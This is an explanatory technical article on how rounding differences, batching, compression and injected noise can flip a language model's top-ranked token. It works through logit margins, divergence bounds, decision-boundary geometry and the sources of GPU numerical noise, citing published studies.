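# When Small Internal Perturbations Change a Model's Output: Decision Margins, Flip Rates and Thresholds

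## How a language model's internal numbers become a choice

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting it picks the token with the highest score. Computing these scores takes billions of multiplications and additions. The numbers in this calculation can change even when the text stays the same, such as when a different processor rounds them differently, an engineer compresses the model to save memory, or a researcher deliberately adds random noise. Many of these changes don't affect the next token, but others replace it, and the model then continues the text from a different token.

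In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one model, Qwen3-235B, always taking the top-scoring token. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". By the end there were 80 different answers. The prompt and the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) were the same every time. Only the rounding varied, because the server processed the requests in batches of different sizes, which changed the order in which it added numbers. When the company fixed that order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

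### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. The last token of the Feynman sentence is the word "in". The model first looks up this token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In Qwen3, every "in" starts from the same vector, whatever came before it, so at this stage the vector contains no information about Feynman.

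The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. Close to the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer *l* computes

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h is the residual stream at one token position, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block and f(l) the output of its feed-forward block.

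Attention moves information between positions. For the word "in", each attention head (one of several units working in parallel) computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token so far. The head converts these comparisons into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. This can bring information about Feynman and the date to the position of "in". The model stores earlier keys and values in the KV cache, so an error in a stored entry can affect every later token that uses it.

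The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each block, modern models normalise the vector, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Because of that division, a disturbance of fixed length changes the normalised vector less when the original vector is long.

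After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own column of weights in this matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that column with the normalised vector. Because the residual stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into contributions from the embedding, the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks, provided they treat the normalisation's divisor as a constant. A disturbance in an early layer therefore affects the logits both directly, through the sum, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

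### From scores to a token

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

with the sum running over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter. A difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and its unit is the nat. One nat of difference means that one token is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

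Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always emits the token with the largest logit. Softmax preserves the ranking, so the choice depends on the logits alone. Chatbots more often draw the token at random according to the probabilities. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most modern serving software does this by adding a random term, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the maximum. With a fixed random seed, those terms are the same in every run, so a small change in the logits matters in the same way as under greedy decoding, except that the scores being compared include the random terms.

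### Margins and flips

The margin *g* of a decision, which some papers call the gap, is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits. A perturbation is any change to the weights, the arithmetic or the activations (the intermediate values of the calculation) while the input stays the same. Its amplitude is its size, stated as a vector length, an angle, or a number of standard deviations or nats. The margin shift Δ is the resulting change in the margin. A decision has flipped if the top-ranked token differs between the unperturbed reference run and the perturbed run.

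Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 51.2%, 46.3% and 2.5%, and the margin between the top two is 0.1 nats. A perturbation that adds 0.12 to the second logit raises it to 5.02, just above the first. The probabilities become 48.3%, 49.3% and 2.4%, and the model outputs the second token instead of the first. If the logits are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.0, the same perturbation raises the second to only 3.12, which is 1.88 nats below the first, so the output does not change.

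The second token overtakes the first when Δ is below −*g*. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, state the same condition for rounding errors, which change the output only when they are large enough to close the gap between the top two tokens. In a real vocabulary, a token ranked third or lower can also take the lead, but its score has a larger gap to close. The decision boundary is the set of internal states at which two tokens tie for first place, and a flip occurs when the internal state crosses it. The boundary's distance and direction from a given state are geometric properties.

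The flip rate is the share of decisions that a perturbation changes. When the original and perturbed models each generate their own text, the texts differ after the first changed token, so later decisions are no longer comparable. Researchers therefore use teacher forcing, in which they feed both models the same fixed text and record which token each model ranks first at each position.

### How far the whole distribution moved

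A flip is all or nothing. Two other measures compare the full list of probabilities, p before the perturbation and q after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it has a direction, since swapping p and q generally gives a different number. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, puts the undisturbed model in the place of p, because the question is what happened to that model's own decisions. Total variation is

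TV = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|,

the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It runs from 0 to 1. In the example that flips, the first token loses 2.85 percentage points, the third loses 0.14 and the second gains 2.99, so the total variation is 0.030. For a whole text, Felicio averages each measure over all token positions.

The table gives both measures for the two examples and for a third case, in which the perturbation favours the token that already leads. The margin is always the original leader's lead over the original runner-up, so a negative value means a flip.

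| Logits before | Change | Margin before and after (nats) | Flip? | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 4.9, 2.0 | second +0.12 | 0.10, −0.02 | yes | 0.030 | 0.0018 |
| 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 | second +0.12 | 2.00, 1.88 | no | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 | first +2.00 | 2.00, 4.00 | no | 0.132 | 0.167 |

The third perturbation moves more than four times as much probability as the first, and its KL divergence is roughly ninety times as large, but it only makes the model's existing choice more likely. So for a single decision, neither measure is enough to tell whether the output changed. Any link between divergence and flips can only appear in averages over many decisions.

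### Why the order of addition matters

Computers hold most of these numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. For example, a machine that keeps three decimal digits would add 4 to 1,230, get 1,234 and round it back to 1,230. Adding a second 4 would again give 1,230. But if the machine added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1,230, get 1,238 and round it to 1,240. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that this happens because standard arithmetic rounds after every addition and not once at the end.

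Work on language models often uses three binary number formats: BF16 and FP16, which take up 16 bits per number, and FP32, which takes up 32. BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32 in half the bits, so the steps between the numbers it can represent are very coarse.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Step just above 1 | Step between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
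| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that the order of addition changes the result of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so adding 1.0 gives 1.0078. If the sum starts from 1.0, each small number is less than half the gap, so both are rounded away and the result is 1.0. In FP32, the two orders give exactly the same result. A transformer layer computes thousands of sums with thousands of terms each, and the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds the terms can depend on the GPU model and on how many requests it is handling at once.

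Felicio found that BF16 also rounds the logits to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, so the top two tokens tie exactly in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decisions, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. Measuring small margins therefore requires doing the final matrix multiplication in FP32, which is how Felicio recomputed them.

Yuan and colleagues also show a real flip of this kind between two BF16 runs on the same question. In one run, the leading candidates were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led at 46.65%, with "know" at 46.64%. The margin was 0.125 nats in the first run and almost zero in the second, which is consistent with one logit changing by a single BF16 step.

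### Three kinds of perturbation

Rounding differences are unintended but less random than they look. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits each time. The results change with the hardware, the software or the batch size, and a user who sends a request to a busy server controls none of these.

Compression is a deliberate change that engineers make once and keep. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, while pruning sets some weights to zero. Other methods delete whole layers or quantize the KV cache instead of the weights. Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The copies cover nine families of perturbation, one of which is random noise on the weights.

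Experimenters can also inject noise into the activations and choose its location, direction and amplitude. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) altered the output of every attention and feed-forward block while the model processed a chosen sentence. It either added Gaussian noise with a set standard deviation or used dropout, which zeroes each entry with a set probability and scales up the rest to compensate. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) added a vector to the residual stream at one token position in a middle layer, then let the model continue from the altered state. The vector was a fifth as long as the distance from that token's activation to the next token's.

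The sizes of these perturbations are given in bits per weight, as a standard deviation or as a fraction of a distance, which have no common scale. But they all affect the network's output, and the margin shift measures that effect in nats, the same unit as the margin it has to overcome.

Much of the interest in flips is practical. Researchers who compare models want benchmark scores that others can reproduce, but Yuan and colleagues found that one reasoning model's accuracy under greedy decoding varied by up to 9% with the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. A customer may want to check that a provider is running the advertised model and not a cheaper compressed one. Even an honest provider's output will not match a rerun exactly, so Karvonen and colleagues test whether the mismatches are larger than benign noise would produce. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead has the provider prove how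 far its logits lie from those of the claimed model, without requiring an exact match. Companies that build on language models also need repeatable outputs for regression tests and for replaying past decisions to a regulator, as Cooper and colleagues point out. In some uses, a single changed token can invalidate the whole result, and Zhu and colleagues give medical diagnosis codes as an example.

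## Distance from the decision boundary, and when a perturbation crosses it

The condition Δ < −*g* covers only a flip between the top two tokens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state a condition that covers every other token as well. Let z(1) be the leader's logit, z(v) the logit of another token v, and d(1) and d(v) the changes that the perturbation makes to them. The top-ranked token changes if and only if some token v satisfies

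d(v) − d(1) > z(1) − z(v).

The left side is how much v gains on the leader, and the right side is the leader's original lead over v. For the runner-up, the left side is −Δ and the right side is *g*, so the condition becomes Δ < −*g*. The condition only rearranges a comparison between two scores, so it holds for perturbations of any kind and size, as long as each run has a single top token.

Du and colleagues also tested whether flips happen where the internal error is unusually large. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 school maths problems, once in BF16 and once in FP16, and the outputs differed on 59. At the measured steps, the distance between the two runs' last-layer activations was 1.02 for the problems whose outputs differed and 1.14 for the rest. The margins were 0.039 and 5.73 nats respectively. The internal error was therefore no larger where the outputs differed.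 This result is more informative than the small margin, which is to be expected at a step where rounding changed the token.

### A margin that rules out a flip

Checking the exact condition requires the logits of both runs. A simpler test needs only the margin *g* and a bound ε on how far the perturbation moves any logit. In the worst case, the top logit falls by ε and another rises by ε, so the gap between them shrinks by 2ε. Every such gap starts at *g* or more and therefore stays at or above *g* − 2ε, so the output cannot flip if *g* > 2ε.

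*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) proves this for text classifiers, and the same proof applies to tokens. The inequality is strict because a margin of exactly 2ε could end in a tie. The paper also gives a sharper version that replaces 2ε with the difference between the largest and smallest changes across all logits. If one logit rises by 0.12 and the others don't change, 2ε is 0.24 but that difference is only 0.12. A decision with a margin of 0.2 is therefore safe, even though it fails the 2ε test.

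A margin below 2ε doesn't mean a flip will happen. According to Du and colleagues, the largest logit change in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens usually occurs at a token whose logit isn't close to the highest. In TinyLlama, the root-mean-square change per logit was 0.026, which suggests that the difference between two logits typically changes by about 0.037 nats.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) used the 2ε bound to choose a range of thresholds to test. When the margin is below the threshold, the server recomputes the token with deterministic arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest tested threshold that made every output reproducible triggered recomputation at 18.56% of steps. Changing the batch size had flipped the token at 0.48% of steps on a maths benchmark, so the server recomputed roughly 39 tokens per flip.

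The size of ε depends on the number format. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that batch-related noise was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32, the ratios expected from their fraction bits. When Sindiramutty fine-tuned models with a penalty on small margins, the remaining flips had a median margin of 0.125, the same as without it. Such training can move decisions away from ties, but it doesn't change the largest hardware perturbation.

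When ε is large, even confident decisions can flip. Some of the classifiers that Kasa and colleagues trained counted word positions from the start of a padded input, so changing the amount of padding altered the vector for every word. This changed about 20% of those classifiers' labels, across a wide range of confidence. Changes in arithmetic alone flipped labels only where the top two classes were nearly tied.

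### Logit margin, probability margin and distance

The logit margin *g* is easy to confuse with two other quantities. The probability margin *m* is the difference between the two largest probabilities. The distance to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest change to an activation vector that produces a tie. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, represents each token's region as a cell in hidden-state space and calls the logit gap a "Voronoi margin", although the gap is not a distance in that space.

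The two margins are related by

m = (p1 + p2) · tanh(g/2),

where p1 and p2 are the two largest probabilities. With a logit margin of 0.1 nats, *m* is 4.9 percentage points if the top two tokens share 97.5% of the probability, but only 0.5 points if they share 10%. The same relative change in the two logits flips both decisions.

The probability margin *m* is useful when only a divergence is known. No flip is possible if *m* exceeds twice the total variation, because the leader's probability can fall by at most the total variation and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount. Felicio proves this, as do Kasa and colleagues. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) shows that a flip is also impossible if *m* exceeds √(2·KL), where KL is the KL divergence. In the earlier example with logits of 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0, both thresholds are about 6 percentage points. The probability margin was 4.9 points,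 so neither test ruled out the flip that occurred.

Distance also depends on how strongly the margin responds to a change in the activations. Let x be the normalised vector after the last layer, and let w1 and w2 be the output vectors of the top two tokens, meaning their columns in the unembedding matrix. The margin is (w1 − w2) · x, so adding a vector r to x changes it by (w1 − w2) · r. The shortest r that brings the margin to zero points directly against w1 − w2, and its length is

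distance = g / ‖w1 − w2‖.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula for linear image classifiers. For an earlier layer, the gradient of the margin, ∇g, replaces w1 − w2. It lists how fast the margin changes with each entry of the activation vector, and to first order the distance is *g* / ‖∇g‖. Because this estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, the DeepFool algorithm moves to the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes.

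The table shows three invented decisions with the same margin of 1 nat.

| Decision | Rival | Gap to rival (nats) | Norm of the difference between output vectors | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | runner-up | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | runner-up | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| C | runner-up | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| C | third token | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Decision A lies eight times as far from its boundary as decision B. The top two tokens in A have similar output vectors, so most perturbations raise or lower both logits together. In decision C, the nearest boundary is with the third-ranked token, even though the second-ranked token has a higher logit. DeepFool accounts for this by taking the smallest distance to the boundary with any other class.

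At the last layer, the gradient's norm depends only on which two tokens have the highest logits. At earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the input, so two texts with the same top two tokens and the same margin can still lie at different distances from the boundary. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) makes a similar point about models that generate text by removing noise from vectors, where two states with equal errors can differ in their chance of recovering the right token. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the margins but doesn't change the decisions or distances. A model with larger margins than another therefore doesn't necessarily make more stable decisions.

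### Independent noise on each logit

If the distribution of the noise is known, the margin also gives the probability of a flip. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, derives it for the simplest case, in which every logit receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such noise terms has variance 2σ², so the probability that the runner-up overtakes the leader is

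P(flip) = Φ(−g / (√2·σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For σ = 0.1 nats, the formula gives these values:

| Margin (nats) | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 7.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |

Raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 nats makes a flip more than a thousand times less likely. However, Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so under this model a flip is possible at any margin.

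The flip probability depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is independent. If the noise on the two logits has correlation c, the standard deviation of their difference is σ·√(2(1 − c)). For a margin of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the flip probability from 24% to 1.3%, because the two logits mostly move together, while a correlation of −0.9 raises it to 30%.

Yashwanth compared the formula with real rounding differences by multiplying a vector by a matrix, once alone and once in a batch of 16. The matrices were random, with 1,024 outputs standing in for logits. Over 10,000 trials, the formula predicted flip rates of 1.36% in BF16 and 0.17% in FP16, but no flips occurred. Yashwanth concluded that the noise is structured and shifts the outputs together. Covariances between different outputs made up 9% of the total absolute covariance in BF16 and 47% in FP16.

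The absence of flips is strong evidence against the formula here, since it predicted about 136 of them in BF16. The reason for the formula's failure is less certain. The covariance shares add up the absolute values of about a million estimates, so sampling error would make them positive even if the noise were independent. Exact ties may also account for much of the discrepancy, because the formula gives every tie a 50% chance of flipping, but the two runs pick the same token if rounding leaves both tied values unchanged. The predicted flip rates are consistent with this explanation, since they differ by a factor of 8 between the formats, as their rounding steps do, while the measured noise differs only by a factor of 2.2. For trained models, Du and colleagues describe the changes to individual logits as neither Gaussian nor independent.

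### Random directions and the worst direction

Whether a perturbation crosses a decision boundary depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose an activation vector with *d* entries lies at distance *r* from a flat boundary. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary reaches it at length *r*, but one in a random direction runs mostly parallel to the boundary and has to be longer. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction the squared component towards the boundary averages 1/*d*. The component itself is typically about 1/√*d*, so the perturbation has to be about √*d* times as long to reach the boundary. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a random perturbation has to be about 64 times as long as one aimed straight at the boundary.

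A perturbation of length L can shift the margin by L·‖∇g‖ nats in the worst direction, but typically shifts it by only L·‖∇g‖/√*d* nats in a random one. With a gradient of norm 1, a perturbation of length 6.4 in 4,096 dimensions could shift the margin by 6.4 nats in the worst direction, or by about 0.1 nats in a random one. A perturbation's length is therefore hard to interpret without its direction.

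Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √*d* relation for classifiers with any number of classes and extended it to slightly curved boundaries. They also studied partly random noise, where an adversary picks the worst direction within a random subspace of *m* dimensions. The factor is then √(*d*/*m*), so it falls to 10 when *m* is 1% of *d*. In tests of this noise on four image classifiers, the average perturbation needed was within 10% of the prediction.

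Those classifiers were very sensitive in the worst direction. For the image network GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the smallest label-changing perturbation averaged 0.19% of the image's length. √*d* is about 400 for such images, so a random perturbation would need to be roughly three quarters as long as the image to change the label.

Real noise can fall between these extremes. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to Gaussian noise with any covariance. The factor usually stays near √*d*, but it falls towards 1 as the noise concentrates on the direction that crosses the boundary. Compression seems to affect margins much as random noise does. Felicio found that, at equal KL divergence, the compression methods moved margins 0.915 to 1.005 times as far as random noise on the weights did.

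The √*d* factor depends on the boundary being nearly flat, because a random perturbation travels a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary. If the boundary has a radius of curvature R, it deviates from a plane by about *d*·*r*²/(2R) over a sideways distance of √*d*·*r*. This deviation is small compared with *r* only if R is much larger than *d*·*r*/2. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires a radius at least 20,000 times the distance to the boundary. A random perturbation can reach the boundary sooner if it curves towards the activation, and may never reach it if it curves away. Fawzi and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of image classifiers' boundaries and found very little curvature except where the boundaries of different classes meet.

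At the scale of rounding errors, the boundary may not be smooth. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered its input vectors until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then varied the input by up to 10⁻⁸ along two directions, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. They found between 779 and 866 separate regions in this grid, where a smooth boundary would have produced a few large ones, and about 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens. The results were similar whether or not the grid included a direction to which the network is normally insensitive. Distance and direction are therefore useful only for perturbations well above the rounding scale.

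### Ties, third tokens and confident errors

Of the 59 problems on which TinyLlama's outputs differed, 30 had an exact tie between the top two BF16 logits at the measured step. With a margin of zero, the software's tie-breaking rule picks the token, and even a tiny change in the other token's favour reverses the choice. Many such ties disappear at higher precision. When Du and colleagues recomputed the final matrix multiplication in FP32 at steps with a margin below 0.001, the share of problems with identical outputs in both formats rose from 41% to 63%. Recomputing only the top two logits worked just as well. Rounding the logits more coarsely, so that nearly equal values would count as ties in both formats, had no effect.

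A third token can take the top spot even when the first two keep their order. Suppose the logits are 5.00, 4.90 and 4.70, and a perturbation changes them to 4.80, 4.75 and 4.90. The first token still scores higher than the second, but the third now scores highest. However, Felicio found that under small to moderate compression, the runner-up replaced the top token in a median of 87% of flips, rising to 92% when the KL divergence was below 0.05 nats.

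Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern for changes in batch size. In four Llama and Qwen models, the top token in one run ranked in the top two in the other run in 94% to 99% of flips, and always in the top three. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, where the token ranked in the top two in only 70% of flips and below 50th in about 10%. At the steps where this model's output flipped, an average of only about three tokens, including the top one, were within 2 nats of the top score. Some of the new top tokens must therefore have been more than 2 nats behind before the flip, so those flips were not near-ties.

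The margin also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, shows images that people can't recognise but that networks assign to a class with at least 99.6% certainty. At that level, the logit margin is at least 5.5 nats, and independent noise of 0.1 nats per logit would almost never change the answer. An output can therefore be stable under noise and still be wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that moving a misclassified input across the nearest boundary might even correct the error.

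## Where internal noise comes from and whether it accumulates

When a GPU multiplies a vector by a matrix, each entry of the result is a sum of thousands of products. The GPU can compute a whole sum on one processing unit, or split the sum into parts, add up each part on a different unit and then combine the subtotals. Splitting is faster when there are few sums to compute, because many units would otherwise be idle. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty explain that the software chooses a method from the shape of the matrices, which depends on how many requests share the batch. It might split a sum of 4,096 products into four parts when a request runs alone, but add all 4,096 on one unit when the same request runs in a batch of 32. GPU models also differ in hardware and software, so two of them can add the same terms in different orders.

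Changing the order of addition has only a tiny direct effect, because GPUs do most of the addition in FP32. Zhu and colleagues examined the machine instructions that an Nvidia A100 executes when it runs a language model. They found that matrix multiplication, normalisation and most other operations read 16-bit numbers but calculate in FP32. The GPU then rounds each result to 16 bits and stores it for the next operation.

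To find out which step causes the error, they recorded the inputs to each operation at 1,024 token positions and repeated the calculation entirely in FP32, in the usual BF16 version, and with FP32 arithmetic but BF16 inputs and outputs. The last version reproduced almost all of the usual BF16 version's error, so the error comes from rounding the stored values and not from the arithmetic in between. Attention was the exception, because its software also rounds some intermediate results and does some multiplications in TF32, a format with only 10 fraction bits.

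The order of addition still matters, because it can decide which way a result rounds. BF16 has no numbers between 1 and 1.0078125, so a sum just below the midpoint of 1.00390625 rounds down and a sum just above it rounds up. If one order gives 1.0039061 and another gives 1.0039064, the results round to 1 and 1.0078125, which makes the difference tens of thousands of times larger. Two sums that differ by two FP32 steps round differently in only about 1 case in 33,000. But a model with several billion parameters stores more than a million intermediate values for each token, so a few are likely to round differently every time.

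Zhu and colleagues measured how far a BF16 run lies from an FP32 run, not how far two BF16 runs lie from each other. The average error was nearly the same on the A100, the H100 and AMD's MI300X. However, the individual rounding errors can differ between GPUs, and those differences make two servers give different results.

### How large the noise is

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the noise at the output by running the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. They recorded how much the margin changed at 32,640 positions. Running each text alone a second time produced no flips, so the changes came from batching.

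| Format | Smallest nonzero change (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) | 99.9th percentile (nats) | Exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 0.375 | about 50% |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 0.047 | about 50% |
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | about 5% |

The smallest nonzero change is one rounding step, so it differs between the formats by factors of 8 and 8,192, which follow from their numbers of fraction bits. In the two 16-bit formats, about half of the changes were exactly zero. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty attribute this to differences too small to move a logit by one step.

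Going from FP16 to FP32 reduces the total noise by less than the factor of 8,192 that the extra fraction bits suggest. The standard deviation fell only about 870-fold, because the FP32 steps are fine enough to show the error that accumulated during the calculation. Zhu and colleagues' data also show a smaller reduction. They measured the squared error just before the final matrix multiplication in five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The square root of that error was about 5 to 7 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and about 350 to 600 times as large in FP16 as in FP32.

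Within one format, the size of the noise hardly varied. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 64 changed its standard deviation by 3%, and the position in the text changed it by about 5%. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the software added the terms in the same order for all three. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tested six other possible predictors, such as activation size and how widely attention was spread, and none changed the noise by more than about 40%. The noise was slightly smaller where the model was less certain, so a flip at a near-tie doesn't need an unusually large perturbation.

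But at some text lengths, the noise disappeared. With texts of 512 tokens, the margins were identical at every batch size. With 384 tokens, they were identical in a batch of 32, but about 54% changed in batches of 8 and 16. A lab that tests only one text length could therefore wrongly conclude that its system is deterministic. On Apple's Metal software, the output was identical bit for bit in all the configurations tested.

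The noise also differs between models. Chu and colleagues compared BF16 logits from a batch with those from a deterministic run and recorded the largest change among the top 50 tokens. The median was 0.25 nats for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.33 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 for Qwen2.5-14B, but 1.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen2.5-14B was less noisy than Qwen2.5-7B.

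### New errors, earlier layers and earlier tokens

By the time a layer adds its own rounding error, its inputs already contain errors. Let h be the exact residual stream entering a layer, c the exact contents of its KV cache, and F the exact calculation up to the end of the attention block. A prime marks the low-precision version of each. Zhu and colleagues split the total error as follows:

F′(h′, c′) − F(h, c) = [F′(h′, c′) − F(h′, c′)] + [F(h′, c′) − F(h′, c)] + [F(h′, c) − F(h, c)].

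The first bracket is the new error that low-precision arithmetic adds when it starts from the same inputs as exact arithmetic. The second is the error from earlier tokens, carried through the cache, and the third is the error from earlier layers, carried through the residual stream. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact. The feed-forward block doesn't read the cache, so its error has only two parts.

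Estimating each layer's share of the final error requires further assumptions. Zhu and colleagues ran each model in BF16 and FP32 on the same text and compared the internal values. For each block, they fitted a linear relation between the error it added and the error in its inputs. They counted the error that would remain with error-free inputs as new error from that block. They then worked backwards from the last layer to assign each source a share of the final error. This method assumes that errors from different layers don't systematically reinforce or cancel each other. They estimated that the layers contribute very unequally and that the earliest ones contribute little.

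Changing the precision of individual parts is a more direct test. For Qwen3-14B, ordinary FP16 gave a final mean squared error of 0.000026. Keeping the residual stream and the operations' outputs in FP32 reduced it to 0.0000069, even though the matrix multiplications still used FP16 inputs. Most of the remaining error came from attention and the cache. The queries, keys and values were then stored as 16-bit integers with a shared scale, which use FP16's exponent bits for extra precision. This reduced the error to 0.0000014. Finally, splitting each matrix multiplication input into two FP16 numbers, with the second holding the remainder, reduced the error to 0.000000013.

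Each step reduced the rounding of stored values, and together the steps cut the error by a factor of 2,000. This reduction is stronger evidence for the source of the noise than the estimated shares are. Leaving the extra attention precision out of the first 5 to 15 layers worked better than leaving it out of the layers with the lowest estimated contributions. The estimates therefore seem more useful for comparing types of operation than for ranking individual layers.

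### Does the error grow with depth?

Zhu and colleagues found that in BF16 the mean squared error in the residual stream grew exponentially with depth, and concluded that the noise multiplies as it moves through the network. By contrast, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported in *TTrace* that the error stays within a small multiple of the number format's precision. TTrace finds bugs in distributed training by comparing a run on several GPUs with a trusted run on one, so it needs an estimate of how large a difference rounding can cause.

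Their proof assumes that each layer enlarges a small change by at most a factor close to 1. For a newly initialised transformer layer, they show that this factor is very likely at most 1 plus a term proportional to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the residual stream vector. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and *d* is 4,096, the factor is 1.016 per layer, which compounds to 1.6 over 32 layers and 7.3 over 128. Under further assumptions about rounding, the expected relative error after L layers is at most roughly proportional to L times the format's precision. When Jiang and colleagues slightly perturbed the input of a GPT model with up to 128 layers, the relative error rose gradually and stayed close to BF16's precision, whereas real bugs caused errors about 100 times that precision.

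Jiang and colleagues report the relative error, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation vector, whereas Zhu and colleagues report the error without dividing. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and error 0.1 in an early layer, and length 1,000 and error 10 in a late one. The squared error has grown by a factor of 10,000, but the relative error is 1% in both layers. The model normalises the residual stream before it computes the logits, so only the relative error affects them.

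The final errors that Zhu and colleagues report are consistent with this. After the last normalisation, the mean squared error in BF16 was between 0.0013 and 0.0046, depending on the model, which is a typical error of 0.036 to 0.068 per entry. Normalisation scales the entries to a root mean square of 1, then multiplies them by learned weights. If those weights are close to 1, the relative error even after dozens of layers is about 4% to 7%, only five to nine times BF16's precision of 0.0078. Larger weights would make the relative error smaller.

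Steady multiplication is also unlikely because the early layers contribute little to the final error. If each layer multiplied the existing error, the earliest errors would have grown the most and dominate at the end. A simpler explanation is that later layers introduce larger errors. Floating-point rounding errors are proportional to the numbers they affect, so they grow with the norm of the residual stream even if no layer amplifies earlier errors. Measuring that norm at each layer would show how much of the growth this explains.

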